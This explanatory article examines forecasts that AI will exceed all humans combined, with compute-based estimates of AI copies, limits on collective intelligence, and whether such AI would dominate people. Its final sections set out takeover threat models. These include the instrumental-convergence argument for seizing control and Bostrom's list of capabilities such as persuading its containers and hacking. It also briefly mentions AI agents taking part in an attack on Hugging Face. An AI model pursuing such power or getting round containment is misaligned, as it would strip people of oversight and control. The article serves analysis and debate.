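# Artificial Intelligence Beyond All Humans Combined, and Whether It Would Dominate Them

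## What it means for AI to exceed all humans combined

An artificial intelligence (AI) that exceeds all humans combined is a hypothetical system, or large group of systems, that would outperform humanity as a whole, not just its most capable member. It would be an extreme case of superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Some people who build AI expect it around 2030. Many who fear it think it would take control and people would lose their say over their own future. Whether such an AI will arrive is a separate question from whether it would take control, and the forecast that it will arrive can itself mean several different things.

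### The forecasts

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, has repeatedly claimed that AI will surpass all humans combined. In March 2024, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said on a podcast that AI would match any person by 2029. Musk replied on X that AI would probably surpass any single human the following year, and that "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined" (quoted in FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*).

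A month later, Musk repeated the forecast to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He said AI smarter than any one human would come "probably around the end of next year", and "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would "probably exceed all humans in 5 years" (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). In the same interview, he gave a slightly longer timeline for AI smarter than the smartest human, "within two years" (HeraldLIVE, 2024).

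Newspapers paraphrased Musk's five-year forecast in two ways. The Irish Times (2024) wrote that AI's capabilities would exceed those of all humans, while Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, wrote that AI would be smarter than every human on earth, which could mean each person individually. Musk almost certainly meant all humans together. He spoke of a total, and a month earlier he had written "combined". He had also just given an earlier date for AI beating any one human, so a later date for beating each of them would have added almost nothing.

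It is less clear what he was totalling, because "sentient compute" is not a standard quantity. His argument for the date was mostly about hardware. He put the growth in AI computers at tenfold at least every nine months, which compounds to about 4.6 million-fold over five years. That is an argument about how much thinking machines will do, not how good it will be.

By January 2026, Musk had moved his predicted year to 2030. According to Fortune, he told the podcast Moonshots he was confident that AI would "exceed the intelligence of all humans combined" by that year. At the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month, he predicted that "by 2030 or 2031" AI would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Musk Predicts AI Will Outpace Human Intelligence by 2026*). In June he wrote on X, "AI probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence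 in 4 or 5 years" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*). In July he told The Economist, "I think AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years" (quoted in Nairametrics, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years*, 2026).

The table compares these dates with Musk's forecasts for AI that outdoes a single person. It starts with Fortune (2022), which reported that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the range and flexibility of a human mind, by 2029.

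| When Musk spoke | AI beyond any one human | AI beyond all humans combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2029 (AGI) | no date |
| March 2024 | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | end of 2025, or 2026 | 2029 |
| January 2026 | end of 2026 | 2030 or 2031 |
| June 2026 | no date | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | no date | about 2031 |
| August 2026 | end of 2027 (anything digital) | no date |

Between April 2024 and July 2026, the forecast date for AI to pass all humans combined moved back by about 27 months, so it stayed five years away. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, counts the end-of-2025 forecast as a failure and regards the August post as the same prediction with a later date. He offered to bet a million dollars against each and got no answer. His criticism seems fair for the forecasts about passing a single human, though Musk moved those dates up from 2029 to 2025 before pushing them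 back. The forecast for all humans combined can't be scored until 2029 at the earliest.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who works on AI, described the same idea in September 2026 without saying when it might happen. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he gave the example of "some AI or massive cluster of AIs" that together would be smarter than "all 8 billion of us". He said this "would certainly count" as superintelligence, which implies that something less capable would also qualify. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that petitions for a halt to superintelligence, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could arguably meet that definition by outperforming each person individually. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that current systems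 are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

Later that autumn, claims about expert performance grew bolder. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in November that AI had been "mostly not as smart as our smartest scientists" at the start of the year and was now mostly smarter. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*, reported this with open disbelief. If Altman is right, Musk missed his 2025 date by less than a year. Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote that models are now intelligent enough to surpass humanity in every field. According to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, Wang thinks they still lack field-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. AzerNEWS's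 *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* reports that Musk agreed in late November that superintelligence and robots would vastly outperform people in all fields, but he gave no new date for AI to exceed all humans combined.

It has become hard to tell which claim a speaker is making with the word "superintelligence". According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, President Trump signed an order in late September directing US federal agencies to use the word instead of "artificial intelligence".

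### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its first well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which compares the machine with one person at a time. He extended the comparison to humanity as a whole by arguing that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

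In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimated the capacity of one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and rounded the population up to 10^10 people, which puts all human thought at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars of spending in one year would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The comparison assumes that calculations per second are a measure of intelligence.

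Musk used energy in much the same way in a June 2026 post, quoted by Business Today (2026). He wrote that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would give much more than a million times the intelligence of all humanity. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 1.6 × 10^11 watts, so a millionth of the Sun's output is about 2.4 billion times the power that all human brains use. The figure for intelligence follows only if AI turns power into thought about as efficiently as the brain does, and if thought of that kind can be added together.

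Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, asked what kind of superiority was at stake. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms:

- Speed superintelligence can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. At a millionfold speed-up, a year of thinking would take about half a minute.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far outstrips anything that exists now.
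- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, much as a person can follow arguments that no chimpanzee could follow at any speed.

Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the other two. Until then, they have different strengths. A speed superintelligence still has to wait for slow experiments, and a collective one gains little on problems that can't be split into parts.

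### Four readings of one phrase

"AI exceeds all humans combined" can mean at least four things, and each can be true while the one after it is false.

An AI might be better than every individual person at every task and still do far less thinking in a year than humanity as a whole. Suppose a company builds such an AI but has enough hardware to run only a thousand copies at once, each doing the work of thirty people. The company then has the equivalent of 30,000 superb workers, in a world with more than three billion ordinary ones.

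Exceeding all humans combined could mean that AI does more cognitive work in a year than all people together. Kurzweil's sum and Musk's total of sentient compute both suggest this reading. But if each copy of an AI were only as able as a competent clerk, enough copies could write and calculate more than the human race without settling any question beyond a clerk. One user made a similar point in reply to Musk's June post, saying that the summed intelligence of all mammals may already exceed that of all humans, which would be "Possibly true but meaningless". Jephte Ioudom, the founder of a software consultancy, raised another objection, telling Nairametrics that no two human brains are the same. Variety does not lower a total, but it helps a group solve problems because its members can try different approaches and catch one another's mistakes.

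AI might solve problems that the best organised human effort cannot. The benchmark is humanity's collective capability, meaning what people can achieve when they divide work, share knowledge and coordinate. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved for 167 years when, on 21 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed a proof found with the help of the company's model Claude. Raj described the proof as still under scrutiny, while ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treated the problem as solved. If the proof stands, it is striking evidence in one field, but a person also worked on it, and people's failure to find a proof so far does not show that they never could have.

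AI might win a contest against a united humanity. Mathematical ability alone would not be enough, since a system that proves theorems beyond any mathematician can still sit in a data centre whose staff are free to switch it off. To win, it would also need ways to act in the world, and supplies of electricity and parts that its opponents could not cut. The four readings are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. A machine could write worse poetry than good poets and still win a war, and a pathogen can devastate a population without solving any problem.

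In his July interview, Musk used several of these meanings. He began with the sum of human intelligence. He then said there would be nothing AI could not do better than humans, "apart from being human, perhaps", which is a task-by-task comparison. Then, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years*, he likened people beside a vastly more intelligent AI to chimpanzees beside humans, and thought it "unlikely" that humans would still be in charge in ten years. That last claim is about who would be in control, which does not follow from AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence.

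### The argument for domination

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to get something else, as a traveller wants a ticket. An agent "wants" a result, in this sense, if it reliably steers towards it, whether or not it has feelings. An AI is misaligned if its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intended. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against opposition. Domination is lasting control by one party over what another can do or have, whether by force or by holding every decisive resource.

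Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, greater intelligence is already very close to greater power. A narrower definition, which AI tests come closer to measuring, is skill at solving problems, including proving theorems, planning, predicting and writing code. Someone who shows that an AI has more of this skill and concludes that it can achieve its goals against human resistance has switched definitions. Here "intelligence" has the narrower meaning, so that its connection with power remains an open question.

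With those terms the reasoning from forecast to fear has four steps:

1. AI surpasses humanity.
2. Surpassing humanity gives the AI power over it.
3. The AI has a motive to use that power.
4. Nothing makes restraint the better course for the AI.

If all four steps hold, the AI dominates. The difficulty of the first two depends on what "surpasses" means. If it means that AI does more cognitive work than all people, the trend in hardware supports the first step, but the second needs a long separate argument. If it means that AI would win against a united humanity, the second step is true almost by definition, so of the two, only the first needs a substantial argument. The argument is persuasive only if "surpasses" keeps the same meaning throughout. The second step also comes in degrees, the highest being a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one party to impose its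 will on the whole world.

The third step usually rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as resources and survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. An AI with harmless aims could therefore still have a reason to take control. The fourth step is separate because having such a reason does not settle what the AI will do. An attempt to take control can fail or wreck things the AI needs. People may be worth more to the AI as trading partners than as subjects, and other AIs may punish the attempt.

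The conclusion requires all four steps, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the steps before it, should give all four together 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the figure is about 6 per cent. In either case, the chance of domination involving AI is at least that high, because it could also happen in other ways. In a post quoted by CBS News, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned of superintelligences "obedient to the commands and values of a tiny handful of people". Such systems could dominate others on their owners' behalf without any motive of their own.

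## How many AI copies could run, and whether their intelligence adds up

Musk and Kurzweil both reach their dates by adding up hardware. Such totals are plausible because creating a model takes far more computing power than using it. A company that has just trained a model therefore has enough computers to run a huge number of copies, or running instances, of it. Counting the copies is fairly easy, but it is harder to say whether a million of them can do a million times as much as one.

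### From one training run to millions of copies

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each active weight, a learned number that the model uses for that token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, because the computer runs the model forward over the text and then works backwards through the model to correct the weights. The compute used to train a model could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on.

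If a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, the same compute could then generate 90 trillion. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens a day. At that rate, 90 trillion tokens would equal 375 million days of this thinking, or a year's work for 1.5 million people. The real figure would be lower, since chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model.

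Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to a much more capable model in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could instead run about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

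Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who had used the brain as a guide to how much compute a transformative AI would need. He treated 300 million as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less compute, which might take their number into the billions. He argued that even copies no better than skilled people would be a threat to civilisation if they worked together and were about as numerous as people.

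His training figure seemed far off in 2022, when training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, a training run of 10^30 FLOP would come around 2029. Nobody knows whether a model of that size could do everything a remote worker does, or whether 10^14 FLOP per second would be enough to run it.

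MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the compute available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Together, those trends would let the number of AI copies of fixed ability grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 per cent a year, so they conclude that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort.

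One illustration starts with 100,000 AI researchers who match human experts. At 25-fold growth a year, they would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months, and its eight billion people about two years after that. In the conservative case, where effort grows fivefold a year, the first step takes about three years and the second about another four.

The comparison is uneven because MacAskill and Moorhouse count every improvement in AI researchers' hardware and software, but count human researchers only by head. People also get faster computers and better software each year, and now they have AI assistants. Allowing for this would narrow the gap, but would not close it unless human researchers were becoming many times more productive every year.

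### When the count passes eight billion

All these estimates fit one formula:

human-equivalent workers = (compute available / compute per copy) × relative speed × relative quality

Relative speed is how much work a copy gets through compared with a person over the same period. Most people work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a copy that runs day and night at a human pace has a relative speed of 4.2. A company can also make each copy think faster, but faster copies use more compute, so it can run fewer of them. Relative quality is how much a copy's work is worth compared with the same amount of human work.

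Epoch AI publishes the best public figures for compute, measured in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* defines this unit by comparing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with that of Nvidia's H100 processor. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The stock had tripled that year, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. If 16 million were running and that number grew slightly less than threefold, about 45 million would be running at the end of 2026.

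Chips rarely run at peak speed. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI puts the output of 480,000 H100-equivalents at about 10^25 FLOP a day, or 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, roughly an eighth of the peak. At that rate, 45 million H100-equivalents do about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

The compute per copy is much less certain, since no one has built a copy that can replace a person at everything. Most estimates use the human brain as a stand-in. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between its cells, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not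 that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. He warned that this software might be very hard to create. He gave a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 would be needed.

At 10^15 FLOP per second per brain, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 match about 11 million brains. Matching eight billion brains would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP per second, about 740 times as much computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the installed total grows at the same rate, it will match eight billion brains in a little over seven years, in early 2034. The table shows the same calculation with Carlsmith's low and high figures and with faster and slower growth. It sets relative speed and quality to 1 and assumes that every chip runs copies.

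| Case | FLOP per second per brain | Yearly growth in compute | Passes 8 billion people | Passes 10 million researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10^13 | 3-fold | late 2028 | by about 2023 |
| Middle | 10^15 | 2.5-fold | early 2034 | about the end of 2026 |
| Late | 10^17 | 2-fold | early 2043 | mid-2033 |

The dates depend most on the brain estimate. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a tenfold change in any input shifts the crossing by two and a half years, so Carlsmith's range alone covers ten years. A twofold error in the number of chips shifts it by only nine months.

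AI computing capacity is growing far more slowly than the tenfold every nine months that Musk assumed. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months, or grows about a hundredfold over five years. The rate was about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, though it is not statistically significant. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older forecast, projected that the world would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which the current trend would slightly exceed.

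Meeting the middle date would also take a great deal of money. A dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year, so for compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must rise by about 68 per cent a year. Spending on chips and data centres was approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 per cent of world output. Seven more years of such growth would take it to about $38 trillion a year, around a third of current world output. AI 2027 looks only three years ahead, where money is less of a limit. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at the same rate, the middle date would slip to the early 2040s.

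Better software could bring the date forward. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If the compute needed per copy fell only threefold a year from 10^15, the middle case would cross in early 2030, which is Musk's date. But those price falls are for things AI can already do, and Carlsmith's figure is already based on good software. Chips' capacity to run agents is also growing faster than their peak arithmetic speed, because it depends on memory and the links between chips too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute. With 4.6-fold annual growth, the middle case would cross in 2031.

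Epoch AI has also estimated the number of workers from the tokens a model generates, rather than by comparison with the brain's computing power. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. At 240,000 tokens for a day of human thought, that is the output of 80 million people. However, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million. Combining these two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The brain method gives about 100,000 for the same hardware, or about 60 to 70 times fewer. (The article says 500 times, which doesn't fit its own figures.) In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed estimates more roughly that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, which is within a factor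 of about three of Epoch AI's result.

Scaling the estimate of 7 million workers up to 45 million H100-equivalents gives about 660 million workers, and the total passes eight billion in the autumn of 2029. The scaled interval runs from about 40 million to 28 billion workers, so its upper end already exceeds the human population. These workers do only the tasks that AI can already do.

The count for researchers provides a check on the brain comparison. In the middle case, the world's AI chips match the brains of ten million researchers at about the end of 2026, and more than a year earlier if the researchers work 40-hour weeks. Yet AI does not do half of the world's research. Much of the hardware is used to choose advertisements, make videos or train new models, and the copies that do work on research still can't do large parts of a researcher's job. The brain comparison sets relative quality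 to 1, but for research as a whole it is evidently well below that.

The world total is also split among many owners. By the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other leading developer, and the five largest together used about 6.1 million. If "an AI" means the copies that one company runs, the dates for matching eight billion people should be more than two years later.

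### Work that has to happen in order

Multiplying workers assumes that they can all work at once. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl explained why more processors do not speed up a job without limit. If a fraction s of the job must happen in sequence and N processors share the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a job would take one worker 100 days, and 5 days of that work must be done in sequence while the rest can be split evenly among any number of workers. A hundred workers would finish it 16.8 times faster than one, and a thousand would finish it 19.6 times faster. Even a million would finish it just under 20 times faster, because the sequential work would still take 5 days.

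Amdahl's law limits the speedup on a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. A million copies may not prove one theorem much faster than a thousand could, but they can work on a thousand times as many theorems. A company can also shorten the sequential part by running each copy faster. If every copy thinks ten times as fast as a person, and the sequential part is all thinking, the maximum speedup rises from 20 times to 200 times.

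MacAskill and Moorhouse use a smaller penalty for research. They assume the rate of progress rises with research effort to the power 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in effort speeds research up about thirtyfold. They also assume ideas get harder to find as technology advances. On those assumptions, effort would have to rise 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of ordinary progress into it. Their conservative forecast is a ten-million-fold rise, enough for more than three hundred years of progress.

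The two penalties give similar results for small increases in the number of researchers but very different results for large ones, because Amdahl's formula puts a ceiling on the gains and a power of 0.75 does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the 0.75 figure from earlier economists as an assumption, and they say the true value is hard to estimate for the economy as a whole. Research effort has never grown ten-million-fold, so we can't tell from experience whether the gains would continue at that scale or hit a ceiling.

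Many of the sequential steps in science also happen outside a computer. Patients in a drug trial take months to respond, crops take a season to grow, and a particle accelerator takes years to build. More copies can design better trials and run more of them at once, but they can't complete a five-year follow-up in one year. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these delays would make progress slower than they forecast, and would affect drug development and high-energy physics more than mathematics or computer science. But they argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so a few slow fields need not hold back the rest.

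Computers can also replace some experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predictions. By one estimate, laboratories would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match what it did in one year. But AlphaFold could not have started without the well over 100,000 structures it learned from, which experimenters had worked out over half a century. In a field without such data, researchers would first have to wait for experiments to produce it.

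### Copies that make the same mistakes

When many people estimate something independently, their errors tend to cancel. Copies of one model have the same weights and the same training, so they tend to be wrong in the same way. Statisticians express this with r, the correlation between the errors of any two judges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of N equally good judges is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

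effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With r at 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent judges and a million are worth 10. Adding more copies can't raise that number above 1/r.

Even language models from different companies share errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors. Copies of a single model presumably share more errors, though developers can reduce the overlap by giving copies different instructions or mixing several models.

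This is less of a problem than it sounds, for two reasons. The formula applies when judges average their opinions on the same question, so it doesn't cover a million copies proofreading a million different books. And a thousand wrong answers don't matter much if someone can recognise the right one, for example by testing a program. Shared blind spots are still a problem in that case, because all the copies may miss the same idea.

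The formula also applies to people, who share textbooks, news and habits of thought. If human errors correlated at 0.1, eight billion people would be worth ten independent judges too. Correlated errors therefore weaken the case for adding up people in the same way as for adding up copies. The comparison depends on which side's errors are less correlated, and people's probably are, because they have different upbringings and professions.

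### Groups of people and teams of agents

Experiments on human groups suggest that organisation matters as well as ability. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others. In the first study, of 40 groups of three, a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation and predicted how well a group then played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52). The average intelligence of a group's members did not predict this reliably (0.19). Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions, and worse when a few people did most of the talking.

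Later studies reached different conclusions about how much individual intelligence matters. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Riedl and colleagues, covered 1,356 groups, and its results were closer to Woolley's. How members worked together predicted performance better than their individual skill. The groups in this research are too small to tell us much about a million copies, but the findings make it unsafe to assume that a group's ability is the sum of its members'.

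*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled comparison of AI agents working alone and in teams. It covers 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from three families. The tasks were financial analysis, web research, planning in a game world and office work. Agents in a team either did not communicate, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or combined the last two. Single agents and teams had the same tools and token budget, so a team could not do better simply by using more compute.

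Teams with a coordinator scored 80.9 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on planning, where each step depends on the one before. Teams whose agents did not communicate multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator. Using a team helped little once a single agent could score around 45 per cent.

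These results fit Amdahl's law, with the added drawback that agents use part of their fixed compute budget to talk to each other. But a developer with spare compute could increase that budget, and newer models may coordinate better than those studied. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part together in the July 2026 attack on the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, so large groups can coordinate at least some of the time.

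### Civilisation as the problem solver

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created a well-known series of reasoning tests, objects to measuring intelligence by counting brains. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A person who grew up without these could do little, however good their brain. Very few people with exceptionally high IQs solve important problems, and those who do rely on what others have built. On this view, individuals only contribute to the problem-solving of a whole civilisation, so an AI could not suddenly outgrow civilisation by improving its own "brain".

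Chollet added that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and better instruments to more discoveries, yet its progress has been roughly steady. Some evidence supports this. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the finding that technology advanced at a roughly constant rate between 1930 and 2020 while the effective number of researchers rose twentyfold. They take this as a reason why progress needs ever more researchers, which AI could supply, while Chollet sees the same pattern as a reason to doubt that more intelligence makes progress accelerate.

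His argument works better against a single machine thinking in isolation than against millions of copies of a current model. The copies have learned from much of what people have written down, and they can use the same software, libraries and laboratories as people, where people let them. If civilisation is what makes people capable, AI starts with a large share of it. But AI lacks skills that nobody has written down, and it depends on people for equipment.

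Some problems can also be solved without civilisation's store of knowledge. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from its rules alone, without seeing any human games. After three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go is unusually well suited to computers because the machine can test any idea by playing it out. Ideas in mathematics and programming are fairly easy to test in a similar way, while those in medicine are much harder.

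Some people go further than Chollet and say that civilisation is already a superintelligence. Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the 2010 study of groups, argued in *Superminds* (2018) that companies, markets and governments have long done what no individual could. No single person knows how to build an airliner, but Boeing can build one. If that is superintelligence, people already live with it and restrain it by law, with mixed success. This view also makes humanity harder for AI to surpass, because humanity in 2026 includes millions of people who use AI, and every better model raises their collective capability.

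But a company is an unusual kind of superintelligence, because it can work only as fast as its employees think and meet, can't pursue an idea that none of them understands, and can't copy its best engineer.

A developer can copy a model as many times as its hardware allows. Anything the developer trains into the model is available to every copy at once, whereas a person takes two decades to educate and all that learning is lost at death. Epoch AI points out that millions of digital workers that learned on the job and pooled what they learned could gain knowledge much faster than people do. Developers would first have to overcome some practical problems, since most current models don't permanently learn from their work and retraining takes time. Pooling everything would also make the copies more alike, so their errors would be more correlated.

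The quality of minds can also matter more than their number. In 1999, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against "the world", in which tens of thousands of people voted on each move after four strong players suggested options. In 2017, five of China's best Go players lost to AlphaGo even though they consulted one another throughout the game. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Kasparov game to argue that developers would do better to use compute for smarter copies than for more copies. They also note that in some fields, exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers.

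If they are right, the formula understates what smarter copies could do. It multiplies the number of copies by their quality, so ten copies at one-tenth of the quality count the same as one good copy. That is reasonable for translating documents, but not for a problem that needs an idea none of the ten could come up with.

### How to tell whether AI has passed humanity

To show that AI beats every individual at every task, testers would have to compare it with the best person in each field, on whole jobs that take weeks as well as on exam questions. A single field in which a person still does better would refute the claim. In October 2025, Epoch AI wrote that people could do many tasks that AI could not do with any amount of compute. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Epoch's index of their capabilities has been rising by 14 points a year. But even Altman's claim in November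 2026 that AI is "mostly" smarter than the smartest scientists allows for exceptions. No benchmark covers every job, and the tests would also have to include physical work, which a language model can't do by itself.

To show that AI does more cognitive work than all people combined, researchers would need to estimate how many hours competent people would take to do the useful work AI does in a year. They could sample what AI systems produce, discard what nobody uses, and time people doing the same tasks. The world's workforce of about 3.5 billion works roughly 7 trillion hours a year. At the end of 2026, the hardware estimates range from the equivalent of 11 million brains, about 0.14 per cent of humanity, to 660 million workers, about a fifth of the workforce. Both figures assume that every chip is running copies. AI therefore probably does not yet do more cognitive work than all people,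 but the estimates are too uncertain to rule this out for the tasks it can already do.

To test whether an AI can beat the best organised human effort, independent experts would choose problems in advance, with answers that judges could check. An AI would work on them without human help, and a well-funded human team would work without AI. Research groups have competed in a similar contest since 1994, predicting protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020, so a specialised AI has arguably passed organised human effort on that problem, although people built it for the purpose. The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be a similar case in mathematics if it holds up and the mathematician's part in it was small. AI has not surpassed organised human effort across many fields at once, least of all in fields that depend on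 slow experiments.

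## Whether greater intelligence brings power over humans

An AI that solved problems better than any organised human effort would still have to use its solutions to gain control over people who resisted. Bostrom described how it might do that, and much of the later debate starts from his account.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked when a single party might gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. The holder could be a government or a company as well as an AI. He thought the leading AI project's chance of getting one would depend on how far ahead it was and how fast AI was improving. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then

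leader's capability / runner-up's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, it is 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, and 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. Capability has no agreed unit and rivals can copy or steal ideas, so these numbers only illustrate why the speed of progress matters. Bostrom expected a single winner if AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks, and probably several competitors if that took decades.

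A big lead doesn't guarantee domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs at first and didn't try to rule the world with them.

Bostrom also listed six "cognitive superpowers" that could help an AI win such an advantage:

- Self-improvement: making itself more intelligent, which would strengthen the other five.
- Strategy: making long-term plans that succeed against intelligent opponents.
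- Persuasion: winning over people and governments, including the people whose job is to contain it.
- Hacking: exploiting flaws in software to take over computers, money and machines.
- Technology: inventing weapons and tools of surveillance.
- Economic production: earning money to buy hardware, services and influence.

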